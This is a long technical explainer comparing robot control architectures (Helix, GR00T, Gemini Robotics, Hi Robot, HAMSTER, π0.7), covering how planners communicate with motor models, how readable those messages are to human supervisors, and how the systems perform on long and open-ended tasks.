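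Figure trained System 0 to imitate more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, which it had converted to the robot's joints. The training used over 200,000 parallel simulated environments with varying physical properties. According to Figure, System 0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

Replacing hand-written balance code with a network makes the robot harder to check before approving it for use in a home. In code, a reviewer can look up the condition that triggers a recovery step, change it, and compare the two versions line by line. In a network, the same behaviour depends on millions of weights, so the reviewer has to run tests to find out when the robot takes that step. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because Figure's 100,000 lines of balance code are hard for anyone to understand in full and the company hasn't published them. Simulation also allows far more tests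 than a physical robot could complete, but only of situations that someone thought to simulate.

The joint targets that System 1 passes to System 0 can still be inspected, because they are physical quantities. A program could check whether a target would swing an arm into a person, even though it couldn't check the vector that led to the target. Figure doesn't say whether it runs such a check.

In the main demonstration, the robot empties and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. It performs 61 actions in four minutes without human help, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. The number of attempts matters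 a lot for a sequence this long. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others and without retries, the robot would complete about 54% of runs. At 95% per action, it would complete about one run in 23. Either rate could produce one successful film, and the rate is even harder to infer because Figure says the robot can recover from some errors.

### GR00T: many vectors instead of one

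NVIDIA's GR00T models also use the terms System 1 and System 2, but *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a connection wider than a single latent. The model's VLM turns each camera frame into 64 image tokens and processes them together with the instruction's tokens. The action module then receives one vector per token from the VLM's 12th layer, so three cameras produce 192 vectors for the images alone. Kadam and Parsa nevertheless class GR00T N1 as a dual system, which for them implies a single latent between the networks.

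The action module turns noise into a movement by flow matching, as π0 does, but in four steps instead of ten. (The paper also prints the training target with the same reversed sign.) The module's layers alternate between attention among the action tokens and attention to the VLM's vectors. NVIDIA took these vectors from a middle layer of the VLM because this was faster and gave higher success rates than using the last layer.

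| | Helix | GR00T N1 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the motor part receives from the VLM | One vector | One vector per image or word token, from one layer | Keys and values for every image or word token, from all 18 layers |
| Does the motor part have its own camera input? | Yes | No | No |
| Commands per second | 200 | 120 | Up to 50 |

N1 therefore differs from π0 only in degree. In both, the motor part can use information about a particular spot in the image, such as the rim of the plate, but everything it receives about the scene has come through the VLM. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding et al., 2025) excludes both from the dual systems because of this reliance on the VLM. It argues that a fast system can't run independently of the slow one unless it receives its own live sensor data, such as camera images.

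NVIDIA gives speeds of 10 hertz for N1's VLM and 120 hertz for its action module, but the second figure is the number of commands per second. Producing a chunk of 16 actions takes 64 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, so N1 could start at most about 16 new chunks a second. If a diner's hand gets in the way, N1 can't react until its VLM has processed a new image.

*GR00T N1* also describes its two modules as jointly trained, although NVIDIA kept the VLM's language layers frozen throughout. It trained the VLM's image encoder along with the action module, and gradients from the action loss passed back through the language layers without changing them.

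NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) keeps the entire VLM frozen, including the image encoder. NVIDIA tested N1 and N1.5 on a humanoid robot told to put one of two fruits on a plate. N1 chose the right fruit 46.6% of the time, about what it would get by picking at random, and N1.5 did so 93.3% of the time. When NVIDIA trained both designs from scratch on a simulated benchmark that requires following language, N1 succeeded 52.8% of the time and N1.5 93.2%.

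NVIDIA credits much of the improvement to the frozen VLM and a simplified adapter between the image encoder and the language layers. That fits the results on knowledge insulation, where protecting the VLM from the action expert's errors also helped the robot follow instructions. However, the fruit test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because N1.5 also had a better VLM, more data and an additional training objective. N1 had already frozen the language layers, so freezing them was not new in N1.5.

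N1.5 kept its VLM frozen and had four trainable layers between the VLM and the action module. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) removes those layers and instead trains the top four layers of a new VLM during pretraining. When developers adapt N1.6 to their own robot, they freeze the VLM again by default and train only the action module and the layers that connect to it, according to ManiGuard's *GR00T-N1.6*, the documentation of a third-party version. N1.6 also doubles the depth of the action module to 32 layers. NVIDIA used real-time chunking in some of its robot tests, so the split model still needed a way to smooth the joins between chunks. The company admits that following instructions across several tasks remains difficult.

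NVIDIA now also describes these models as planners. In a January blog post, NVIDIA (2026) claims that N1.6 breaks instructions into stepwise plans. In the April announcement of N1.7, NVIDIA (2026) assigns this work to the VLM, which passes "high-level action tokens" to the action module. The only outputs listed in the announcement are motor commands. A plan to move a cup before reaching for the plate behind it would exist as learned features, and the announcement describes no way to print it. The more tangible change in N1.7 is its training data, which includes 20,854 hours of video filmed from people's own point of view. N1.6 had a few thousand hours of data from remotely operated robots.

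NVIDIA has also previewed GR00T N2, which is based on a world action model. Kadam and Parsa use this term for models that predict future observations as well as actions. A person could look at the predicted observations if the model outputs images rather than more features.

### A split between the cloud and the robot

Google DeepMind split its first Gemini Robotics model in two because a large VLM may not fit on a robot's computer, and sending every image to a data centre takes time. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a backbone that runs in the cloud and a smaller decoder that runs on the robot and compensates for the delay. The developers trained the backbone to imitate a larger reasoning model, a method called distillation, and cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into an action chunk. Because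 each chunk contains a series of actions, the motors still receive 50 commands a second.

A gripper moving at half a metre a second travels about 12 centimetres in those 250 milliseconds. How well the decoder can correct for this depends on whether it has its own camera images, which the report doesn't specify. The report also doesn't describe what passes between the two parts or how the developers trained them, as Kadam and Parsa point out.

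In return, the robot can use a much stronger VLM than it could run onboard. Google DeepMind tested the model on 20 tasks that need dexterity, such as folding clothes, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them without further training. It did better overall than a version of π0 that the company trained on the same data and ran on a local computer. After fine-tuning on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task, the model averaged a 79% success rate on six harder tasks, including 100% on packing a lunch box, which takes more than two minutes.

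The developers attribute these results mainly to the more powerful backbone and the diverse training data. When they trained the same architecture only on demonstrations of the harder tasks, it failed at all of them. Splitting the model between the cloud and the robot made the large backbone usable, but there is no sign that the split improved the movements in any other way.

### How old the vector can be

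If the vector carries up-to-date information about the scene, a robot should do worse when it goes too long without a new one. Cui and colleagues tested this with an open-source system modelled on Helix. They joined LLaVA, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, to a motor policy that already worked on its own. They added a special token to the end of each instruction. A layer then reduced the VLM's output for that token from 4,096 numbers to 512, which the motor policy received as a single vector, as in Helix.

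All the tests took place in CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm receives five instructions in a row and is scored on the number it completes before its first failure. The number of steps the motor policy took for each update of the vector ranged from 1 to 60. The policy could spend at most 60 steps on an instruction, so at the 60-step setting the VLM ran only once per instruction, at the start. The score hardly changed across this range. It also hardly changed when the objects moved while the robot was trying to grasp them.

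To find out why, Cui and colleagues looked for the words whose representations in the model most closely matched the vector at different moments. The best matches were words for the object, action and direction in the instruction, along with some noise. As a blue block slid to the left, the match with "right" stayed higher than the match with "left", and both stayed almost constant. The vector mostly encoded the instruction, and the motor policy could follow the block with its own cameras.

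Another test seems to contradict this. When the researchers removed the images from the VLM's input, the average score fell from 3.45 to 1.77, and they conclude that the VLM's vision must contribute something. But the motor policy scored 3.27 in a larger test when the VLM was replaced with an ordinary text encoder, which also receives no images. So the robot can manage these tasks with text guidance alone, and the low score may be due more to a poor match between the text-only vectors and the motor policy.

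The researchers then tried to make the VLM use its vision by adding an auxiliary training task, in which a small extra layer had to predict the robot's next movements from the vector alone. Good predictions required the vector to contain information about where things were. Adding the task raised the average from 3.45 to 4.01 on the first 100 test sequences, but the gain was smaller over the full 1,000.

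| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Motor policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the VLM | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With the VLM and auxiliary task, new vector every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With the VLM and auxiliary task, new vector every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The scores are averages out of five. On standard instructions, the 7-billion-parameter VLM added almost nothing until the auxiliary task trained it to use the images, and only a little after that. It helped more with unfamiliar wording, where the score rose from 1.42 to 2.26. The last two rows are almost identical, so the motor policy worked about as well with an older vector as with a recent one, even when the vector carried more visual information.

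The experiments also showed that the connection can be fragile. When Cui and colleagues linked the pretrained VLM to the pretrained policy through an untrained layer and trained the system in a single stage, the robot didn't complete a single instruction. The system worked when they trained the connecting layer before joint training. They got the best results by freezing the VLM's weights and training only the special token. On reworded instructions, this scored 2.13, compared with 1.74 when they fine-tuned the VLM, though each score comes from only 100 sequences.

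Results on CALVIN don't establish that Helix could run its VLM only once per task. CALVIN's instructions are short and state the goal, and no event during a task, such as a diner picking up her fork again, changes what the robot should do. Helix was also trained on different data, and its training updated the VLM itself. Still, the speed of System 2 isn't evidence that the motor policy uses its latest output, and Figure has published no test of Helix with a slower System 2.

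### What a supervisor can use

These designs let developers run each network at the speed and on the hardware that suit it, but splitting the networks does not in itself give a supervisor anything to read. Saving every vector that passes through Helix's shared memory would produce a table of numbers, with up to nine new rows a second. The word matching in *OpenHelix* gives a rough idea of such a vector's content, and researchers have developed better methods, but these are tools for analysis rather than messages that the robot produces for people. Figure illustrates what System 2 can specify in Helix 02 with sentences such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", but System 2 still sends System 1 a series of latent vectors.

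Helix does produce one number with an assigned meaning, an estimate of the percentage of the task completed. System 1 outputs it alongside the joint targets, and it is used to determine when the robot should stop. A supervisor could monitor this estimate, but it could also rise smoothly to 100 while the robot clears the wrong plate.

In LCB, a 2024 system that Cui and colleagues consider the first dual-system VLA, the VLM writes a short description of the action together with a special token. The motor policy receives the token's features but not the description, so a person could read "pick up the empty plate" while those features direct the arm to a full one.

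Pausing the reasoner wouldn't stop the robot. System 1 in Helix is a separate process that keeps using the most recent vector. In the CALVIN tests, a single vector was enough to complete a whole instruction. A stop command therefore has to act on the motor policy or the motors. In a walking robot like Helix 02, it also has to leave the balance controller running, or the robot may fall over.

A supervisor can correct the robot by giving a new instruction, which Helix's VLM can use on its next pass, a fraction of a second later. But until the robot moves, the supervisor cannot check whether the model has interpreted the instruction correctly. Someone who asked GR00T N1 for one of the two fruits would have found out which one it had chosen only when the hand moved towards it.

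## Separate planners that instruct a motor model in words, paths or images

In hierarchical designs, a separate planner sends the motor model a sentence, a line drawn on a camera image or a picture of the desired result. If such a planner had sent GR00T N1's motor module the words "pick up the pear", a person could have noticed a wrong choice before the hand moved. Because people and other programs can also interpret these formats, the planner and the motor model can come from different developers. However, each format leaves out information that the motor model has to fill in.

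### An orchestrator that calls the VLA as a tool

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a system with two models, the VLA with the thinking traces and a VLM called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"). The VLM serves as the orchestrator, a planner that calls a motor model as a tool, step by step, and judges when each step is done. A tool is a function outside the model that it can call by writing the function's name and inputs. This orchestrator can call web search as one tool and the VLA as another, giving the VLA a plain-language instruction as input.

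In the suitcase example, these are the texts involved, from the user's request down to single movements.

| Text | Written by | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" | User | Orchestrator |
| Travel itinerary and weather forecast | Outside sources, opened with the user's permission | Orchestrator |
| "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | Orchestrator | VLA |
| "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | VLA | The same VLA |
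| "move the gripper to the left", "close the gripper" | VLA | The same VLA |

Only the third text passes from one model to the other. It mentions the jacket and the luggage but not the forecast. If the orchestrator had looked up the weather for the wrong week, the VLA would still pack the jacket, and a person who saw only this instruction would have no reason to object. The last two texts stay inside the VLA, which doesn't always generate the last kind because it can also carry out "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" directly.

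Both models keep track of progress. When a humanoid was packing objects into a bag, a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next trace was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. A planner doesn't have to send a new message for this kind of correction, because an instruction to put the bottle in the bag would still apply.

The orchestrator decides separately when to send the next instruction. Its developers count ending a step too early or too late as a failure of success detection. For example, if it moved on from the rain jacket too early, the robot might try to close the suitcase with a sleeve hanging out. Sometimes the orchestrator needs several camera views to decide, as when a robot had to move a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl. It also has to answer quickly, because a correct answer about a grasp is useless if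 the object has since slipped. The developers therefore included the model's delay in one of their tests of success detection. For each video frame, they used the latest answer that would have been available by then.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and its streaming planner

Google DeepMind replaced both models in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that the new VLA controls a whole humanoid, including its legs. When told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it down. A planner above a VLA that controlled only arms would have needed other tools for the walking. How much a planner can ask for in one message therefore depends on what the motor model can do. As motor models improve, the planner's messages can become fewer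 and coarser, which also leaves a person fewer to read. Parada says that the planner now handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

The new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, builds on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. It takes in text, images, video and audio but produces only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so it can move a motor only by calling a tool. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes two main improvements in how the planner runs tasks. It processes a continuous video feed, and it can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which removes the "stop-and-think" pauses between steps.

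In Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, the developer declares each of the robot's abilities as a function with a name, a description and a list of inputs. For example, a "navigate" function takes the name of a place as its input. The developer's program then opens a connection to the planning model and keeps it open for the whole task. When the model calls a function, the program runs it on the robot and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next action.

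The "continuous" video is at most one image a second, and an image alone doesn't prompt the model to respond. Google therefore recommends a "heartbeat": every second, the program sends the latest image with a short text that forces a decision. If the current step is going well, the model calls the function "ack" and nothing changes. If the step is complete, it calls "run_instruction" with the text of the next one. If the whole task is done, it calls "reset" and informs the user. The sample text has no option for a step that is going badly, so a developer who wants the robot to retry after dropping a plate would need to add one.

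At this rate, the planner can't steer the arm, which could move half a metre between images. It also can't time a movement precisely. Hansen and Xu tested how well ER 2 identifies the moment of an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If a cup takes five seconds to fill, that is about a fifth of a cup. The motor model would have to stop the pouring itself, or the planner would have to send the instruction early.

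Although the model can plan during a movement, Google requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so that the model waits for the robot to finish before choosing the next step. The heartbeat continues during the wait, and the model can monitor whether a grasp is secure.

Several robots can coordinate in the same way, by calling a function that sends a message. In Google's example, the function sends the message to either the user or another robot. The program speaks the message aloud before delivering it, so bystanders can hear it unless the developer removes this feature. Hansen and Xu show the humanoid Apollo 2 sharing a task with the two-armed Franka F3 Duo.

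### Pairing a planner with another company's robot

Helix's motor policy can use only the vector code it learned together with its own VLM, whereas a planner that writes sentences can instruct a motor model it wasn't trained with. Developers can declare any VLA as a tool for ER 2, and can also declare tools that aren't VLAs. In one demonstration, ER 2 called navigation and arm-movement functions to make Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetch a popcorn snack. This is similar to SayCan's fixed list of skills, except that the planner also fills in each function's inputs.

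Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a person controlling the robot remotely in place of the VLA. A person can follow an instruction like "pick up the plate" as well as a motor model can, but couldn't interpret one of Helix's vectors.

Motor models are becoming separate products too. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a test version of a service that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data and run them from the cloud on their own robots. A planner, a motor model and a robot could therefore come from three different companies. Google DeepMind has also made it easier to adapt a motor model to a new robot. Parada writes that the on-device version of its VLA can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

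However, a shared language doesn't guarantee that the motor model can carry out the planner's commands. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues replaced Hi Robot's planner with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. To keep its commands within the motor policy's abilities, they ranked the most common skill labels in their robot data and instructed GPT-4o to choose from these. It still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". A person reading the commands would easily notice that error, but a sensible command that the arm can't carry out is harder to spot.

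Even in Hi Robot, training examples are the only source of information the planner and motor policy have about each other's abilities. Shi and colleagues suggest giving the planner more information about how well the motor policy carries out each command. ER 2 can receive such feedback because every function call returns a result, but the robot's software must first detect whether the action worked. The function in Google's sample code always returns "success", as a placeholder for developers to replace.

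### What each medium can express

Sentences work well for naming an object or stating an exception, but paths and images are also readable interfaces and convey different information.

| Medium | What it can specify | What it leaves to the motor model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask in words (Gemini Robotics, Hi Robot) | Action, object, destination | Exact grip, force, speed, timing |
| 2D path (HAMSTER) | Route across the image, places to grip and release | Force, rotation, speed, height in free space |
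| Subgoal image (π0.7) | Position of the objects and the gripper | Force, route, time of arrival |
| Episode labels (π0.7) | Speed and quality of the whole task | Force, speed of a single movement |

Words such as "gently" or "by the near rim" can express many of the things in the last column, but they help only if the motor model has learned to move differently when it receives them.

### Spoken corrections in Hi Robot

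Hi Robot's planner also instructs the motor model in sentences, but it doesn't have to detect when a step is finished because it runs again every second. Once a plate is in the bin, for example, the new images lead the planner to give a different command. Shi and colleagues considered detecting the end of each step but found that the simpler fixed schedule worked well.

When the robot has picked up a bowl and the user says "that's not trash", software transcribes the remark. The planner receives the transcript with the current images, so it can work out that "that" refers to the bowl in the gripper. In the tests, the robot put the bowl back down. If the user says "leave it alone", the robot stays away from the object until the user signals that it can return to its earlier task.

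The planner can also answer the user. It writes its answer and the next command as one text, and the software reads the answer aloud and passes only the command to the motor policy. If the planner wrote "OK, I'll leave it" followed by "pick up the bowl", the robot would therefore reach for the bowl.

Recordings of people correcting robots are rare, so Shi and colleagues used another VLM to generate most of this training material. They showed it the camera images and the label of a recorded skill, such as "pick up KitKat", and asked it to invent a remark that might have led to that skill, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" They then trained the planner to predict the label from the remark. A correction can therefore change the robot's behaviour only if the planner has a suitable command for it. Naming an object isn't enough for a remark like "you have to get lower", so the researchers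 also automatically extracted small movements from the recordings, with labels such as "move the right arm to the left", which give a direction but no distance.

### HAMSTER's path on the camera image

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, use a path instead of a sentence. Their planner, a VLM with 13 billion parameters, receives one camera image and an instruction, and writes a list of points:

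p = [(x_t, y_t, gripper_open_t)]_t

x_t and y_t give the gripper's position as fractions of the image's width and height, and gripper_open_t is 1 if the gripper should be open and 0 if closed. To move a plate into a bin, the planner might output (0.30, 0.70, 1), (0.62, 0.55, 0), (0.62, 0.30, 0), (0.85, 0.60, 1). The gripper would approach the plate with its fingers open, close them at the second point, carry the plate past the third and release it at the fourth.

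Software then draws the path on the camera image as a line whose colour changes from start to finish, with circles where the gripper opens or closes. A smaller motor policy receives this image along with the robot's state and a 3D map of the scene from depth cameras. Drawing on the camera image works with most existing policies, but one of them did better with the line in a separate image. Li and colleagues suspect that this policy was breaking up the line when it redrew the scene from other viewpoints.

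Paths are attractive mainly because they are easy to obtain. Someone usually has to label a recording to provide a sentence for every few seconds of movement, and collecting motor commands requires a robot, but software can extract a path from any video that shows a hand or gripper. The training data for HAMSTER's planner included about 320,000 simulated paths and 110,000 from recordings of real robots, none of them from the place where the researchers tested the system. The motor policy needed only 320 episodes of remote control. It was trained with correct paths taken from the gripper's actual movements, but when it runs on the robot, its paths come from the planner and can be wrong.

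The planner runs only once or a few times per task, so its size hardly affects the robot's speed. But it draws its line from a single image, so if a guest then moves her plate, the line still ends where the plate used to be until the planner draws a new one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their paths can't convey force or rotation and don't give the planner a real understanding of 3D space. A point in a flat image could lie at any distance along a line of sight. The motor policy can look up that distance in its 3D map if the point is on a surface, such as a plate, but where the path crosses empty space, the map doesn't contain the distance and the policy has to choose the height.

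The paths also lose most information about timing. Paths extracted from recordings can have more than a hundred points, so the researchers simplify them with an algorithm that keeps mainly the bends. The remaining points are in order but no longer show how long the gripper took between them. If someone held a plate still over the bin to let the sauce drip off, the simplified path would not show the pause.

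The researchers suggest addressing the narrowness of their interface with a learned one, which might convey force and rotation, but a person could then no longer read the message by looking at a line.

### π0.7's pictures of the next few seconds

π0.7, a VLA with 5 billion parameters from Physical Intelligence, accepts several media at once. It can take a subtask in words, but the words may leave out details that matter. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the example of "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A second model can therefore turn the subtask into subgoal images, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

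This second model is a world model, here meaning a network that predicts future camera images. It is based on BAGEL, an existing image generator with 14 billion parameters. From the current camera images and the subtask, it produces up to three pictures, one per camera view. The picture for the wrist camera could show the fingers around the fridge handle. The system requests new pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first, and the VLA keeps controlling the robot with the old pictures until the new ones arrive.

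In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, the two stages are

g* ~ p_ψ(g* | o_t, ℓ̂, m)

A_t ~ π_θ(A_t | o_{t−T:t}, ℓ, ℓ̂, g*, m, c)

Here ℓ is the user's overall task, ℓ̂ is the current subtask, and g* is the set of subgoal images. The labels for speed and quality are m, and the type of motor command is c. The range t−T:t means that π0.7 also receives some recent images.

Unlike the motor policy in Kadam and Parsa's factorisation, π0.7 receives the user's task ℓ as well as the subtask ℓ̂. This could help it refrain from acting when the planner makes a mistake, but it also means that both texts influence the movement.

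Subgoal images make motor control much easier, because the motor model only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the next. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 learned faster with subgoal images, but included them in only 25% of the training examples so that the model would also learn to work without them. They removed the written subtask from 30% of those examples. The robot can therefore work from words or images alone.

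Most of the real images used as subgoals in training came from a random moment in the next four seconds, and the rest came from the end of the subtask. The prompt doesn't label which of these moments an image shows, so it doesn't specify when the robot should reach the pictured state. The image also shows little about force, because a gripper holding a glass lightly can look much like one about to break it.

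Each training episode had a speed label (its length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500), a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the robot was making a mistake. These labels let the researchers train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. A sample prompt for peeling vegetables sets the speed to 8,000 steps, which is 160 seconds at 50 hertz. When running the robot, Ai and colleagues request the highest quality, no mistakes and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded episodes reached. Because the speed label describes a whole episode, it can't make the robot hurry to the table and then slow down with a full glass.

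The effect of the labels can also be strengthened with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step from noise to movement, the model calculates one direction with the labels and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

v = v_with + β (v_with − v_without)

If the direction for one joint is 0.8 with the labels and 0.5 without, and β is 1.7, the model uses 0.8 + 1.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.31. Ai and colleagues use values of β between 1.3 and 2.2.

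A person can also take over from the planner by speaking. Researchers talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Developers can then use such instructions to train a planner that guides the robot through the task without human help. This works because the person and the planner give the same kind of instruction.

### Single models underneath planners

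Many of these systems are hierarchical at one level and monolithic at another. Gemini's orchestrator and VLA form a hierarchy, but the VLA is a single model that can also work without the orchestrator. π0.7 has the same kind of built-in action expert as π0, but it can also run beneath a planner and a world model.

When π0.7 peels vegetables using all its components, the planner first outputs the instruction "pick up the peeler". The world model turns this into pictures of the gripper holding the peeler. The VLM inside π0.7 processes the words and pictures, and the action expert uses the resulting features to produce joint commands. A person could check the instruction and the pictures, but not the features.

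Developers can use either one model or two for planning and movement while keeping the same kind of short instruction between them, as Hi Robot, π0.5 and π0.7 show. Hi Robot's planner and motor policy are separate models that both started from PaliGemma. Shi and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that one model could eventually do both jobs, and π0.5 did so later that year. π0.7 again gets its subtasks from a separate planner, which is a fine-tuned copy of π0.7.

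## Tests on long tasks and open-ended instructions

When a planner and a motor model communicate in sentences, researchers can remove the planner, or replace it with another model or a person, without changing the motor model. Any change in the robot's performance then comes from the planner. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence have both tested their own systems this way and found that the robot did much better with a planner. The reason is harder to identify, because the planner also added size, training data or tools.

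### Eight long tasks with and without an orchestrator

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares three systems: the thinking VLA alone, the VLA with the specialised Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as its orchestrator, and the VLA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an off-the-shelf general-purpose model, as its orchestrator. Four of the eight tasks ran on ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot, and four on a pair of Franka arms. For the Franka arms, the developers had trained the VLA further to make it more reliable on long tasks. They alternated between the systems on the same robot so that a loose joint or a change in the light would affect all three.

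| What the task demands besides movement | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Web search | Sort trash; pack the ingredients for a mushroom risotto; remove food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy can't eat |
| Memory of an earlier scene | Restore a desk to its original state; swap two objects |
| Spatial reasoning and dexterity | Pack a suitcase, including a shirt on a hanger; empty a shelf |
| A long plan | Put blocks in a drawer, in nine steps |

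The thinking VLA alone reached progress scores of at most 44%. With ER 1.5 as the orchestrator, the robot often scored close to 80%.

A progress score gives partial credit. In the risotto task, the robot earns 25% for each of the three ingredients it puts in the basket (mushrooms, rice and stock cubes) and 25% for taking no unrelated actions. A robot that leaves out only the stock cubes scores 75%, although the cook can't make the dish. Read literally, the rule also gives 25% to a robot that never moves.

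The developers chart full success separately, and on long tasks the two measures can be far apart. Suppose a task has nine steps of equal value, each step succeeds with probability p, and the first failure ends the attempt. Then

success rate = p⁹

average progress = (p + p² + … + p⁹)/9

| Chance that one step succeeds | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 44% | 19% |
| 95% | 78% | 63% |

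These numbers are illustrative, but the two progress scores match the ones Google DeepMind reports. Raising the reliability of each step from 83% to 95% would be enough to produce the gap between those scores, and would more than triple the number of finished tasks. A planner can therefore have a large effect on long tasks just by preventing a mistake in about one step in eight.

### What the gap proves

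The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting planning from movement. The developers say the VLA is smaller than the orchestrator, was trained mainly to produce actions, and has a more limited understanding of the world. A larger single network might have closed part of the gap, but they didn't test one.

Unlike the VLA, the orchestrator could also search the web, and three of the eight tasks were chosen to require it. Searching may help less than it seems with the risotto, since a large VLM has probably learned that risotto contains rice. It matters more for sorting trash, because the rules differ from place to place. Two more tasks require the robot to remember how a scene looked before. An orchestrator can keep a description of the desk in its text input, whereas most VLAs work only from the current image. In the other three tasks, the planner helped mainly by breaking the job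 into steps and keeping track of them.

The comparison between the two orchestrators is cleaner because both systems have the same structure and VLA. On the more complex tasks, the progress score was nearly twice as high with ER 1.5 as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If ER 1.5 scored about 80% on those tasks, Flash scored a little over 40%, which is no better than the VLA alone scored on its best task. The total failure rate was 44.5% with Flash and 22% with ER 1.5, mostly because ER 1.5 made fewer planning mistakes.

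A hierarchy can lose much of its advantage if its planner is unsuitable, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will make a suitable planner. On a set of general tests of image understanding, science and coding, ER 1.5 averages 73.8 and Flash 73.1, but on tests of reasoning about physical scenes, ER 1.5 scores 59.6 and Flash 51.2. GPT-5 has a much higher general average of 83.9 but scores only 51.1 on the physical reasoning tests.

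Even these physical tests don't fully explain why ER 1.5 plans better. Half of the score comes from pointing at things in images, and most of ER 1.5's lead comes from that half (52.6 to 39.7). On questions about images and videos, it leads Flash by less than four points and trails GPT-5. But the VLA receives instructions as sentences, not points on an image. Perhaps a planner that locates a bottle more precisely also describes it more accurately, but the tests don't show this.

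Google DeepMind repeated this kind of comparison with newer planners in July 2026. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person moving the robot by remote control. The result with the person is the most informative because a human operator makes few mistakes, so nearly all the difference must come from the planners.

ER 2 still has trouble tracking how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five stages of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and asked the model to assign video frames to them. It chose the right stage 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In a nine-step task, one stage covers almost two steps, so a planner that is off by a stage could skip a step or order one that the robot has already done.

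### Instructions with exceptions

Long tasks test whether a planner can keep track of which step it is on. Open-ended instructions are difficult even when the task is short, because the robot has to work out what the person wants and leave everything else alone. Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on open-ended instructions for clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf.

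In every training recording of the table-clearing task, the robot cleared everything away. The researchers then gave it different instructions, such as "can you clean up only the trash, but not dishes?" To comply, the robot has to recognise that a paper cup is trash and a reusable plastic cup is a dish, and it has to leave the plastic cup where it is, which it never did in training. A planner makes this easier because it can select from familiar actions. Although no recording ends with a half-cleared table, many show the robot picking up a paper cup.

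Shi and colleagues kept the design of the motor policy, π0, and varied what was above it.

| What chooses the next subtask | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing: π0 receives the user's request | Often did what it did in training, such as picking up everything; ignored remarks during the task |
| Nothing, but π0 also trained on the synthetic requests | Still often cleared everything; struggled with partial requests and corrections |
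| GPT-4o, without training on robot data | Misidentified objects, skipped steps, ordered a new pickup with the gripper full |
| Hi Robot's planner, without the synthetic requests | Commands fitted the scene but ignored the user's restrictions |
| Hi Robot's planner | Followed restrictions and adapted to corrections |
| A human expert | The motor policy carried out the commands almost flawlessly |

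Each method was scored over 20 trials per task on instruction accuracy and task progress. Instruction accuracy is the share of the planner's commands that fit both the request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place. Hi Robot did better than GPT-4o and π0 alone on both measures in all three settings, and its instruction accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's.

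With only 20 trials, a robot whose true success rate is 50% could easily score anywhere between about 30% and 70%. Measures that give partial credit vary less, and a consistent advantage across three settings is more convincing than an advantage in any one of them.

The evaluator didn't know which method was running, but still couldn't easily judge the two kinds of system in the same way. π0 writes no commands, so the evaluator had to infer the intended action from the arm's movements. An arm that drifts towards a plate on its way to a paper cup might count against π0, while Hi Robot could get full marks for the written command "pick up the paper cup" before it moved. The missing commands could also have revealed which trials had no planner. Task progress is the fairer measure here because it depends only on where the objects end up.

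When a human expert gave the commands, the same motor policy made hardly any mistakes, so most of the failures in the other trials came from choosing the wrong next step. This test requires a motor policy that takes commands a person can write. As in Cui and colleagues' tests with reworded instructions, the reasoner seems most useful when the request differs from what the motor policy saw in training.

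### Is it the hierarchy or the data?

Shi and colleagues trained Hi Robot's planner on synthetic requests generated by another VLM, so this data, rather than the hierarchy, could explain its better performance. To test this, they trained π0 directly on the same requests, without a planner, and it still did worse than Hi Robot. They conclude that separating reasoning from control helps with multi-step tasks and changing instructions.

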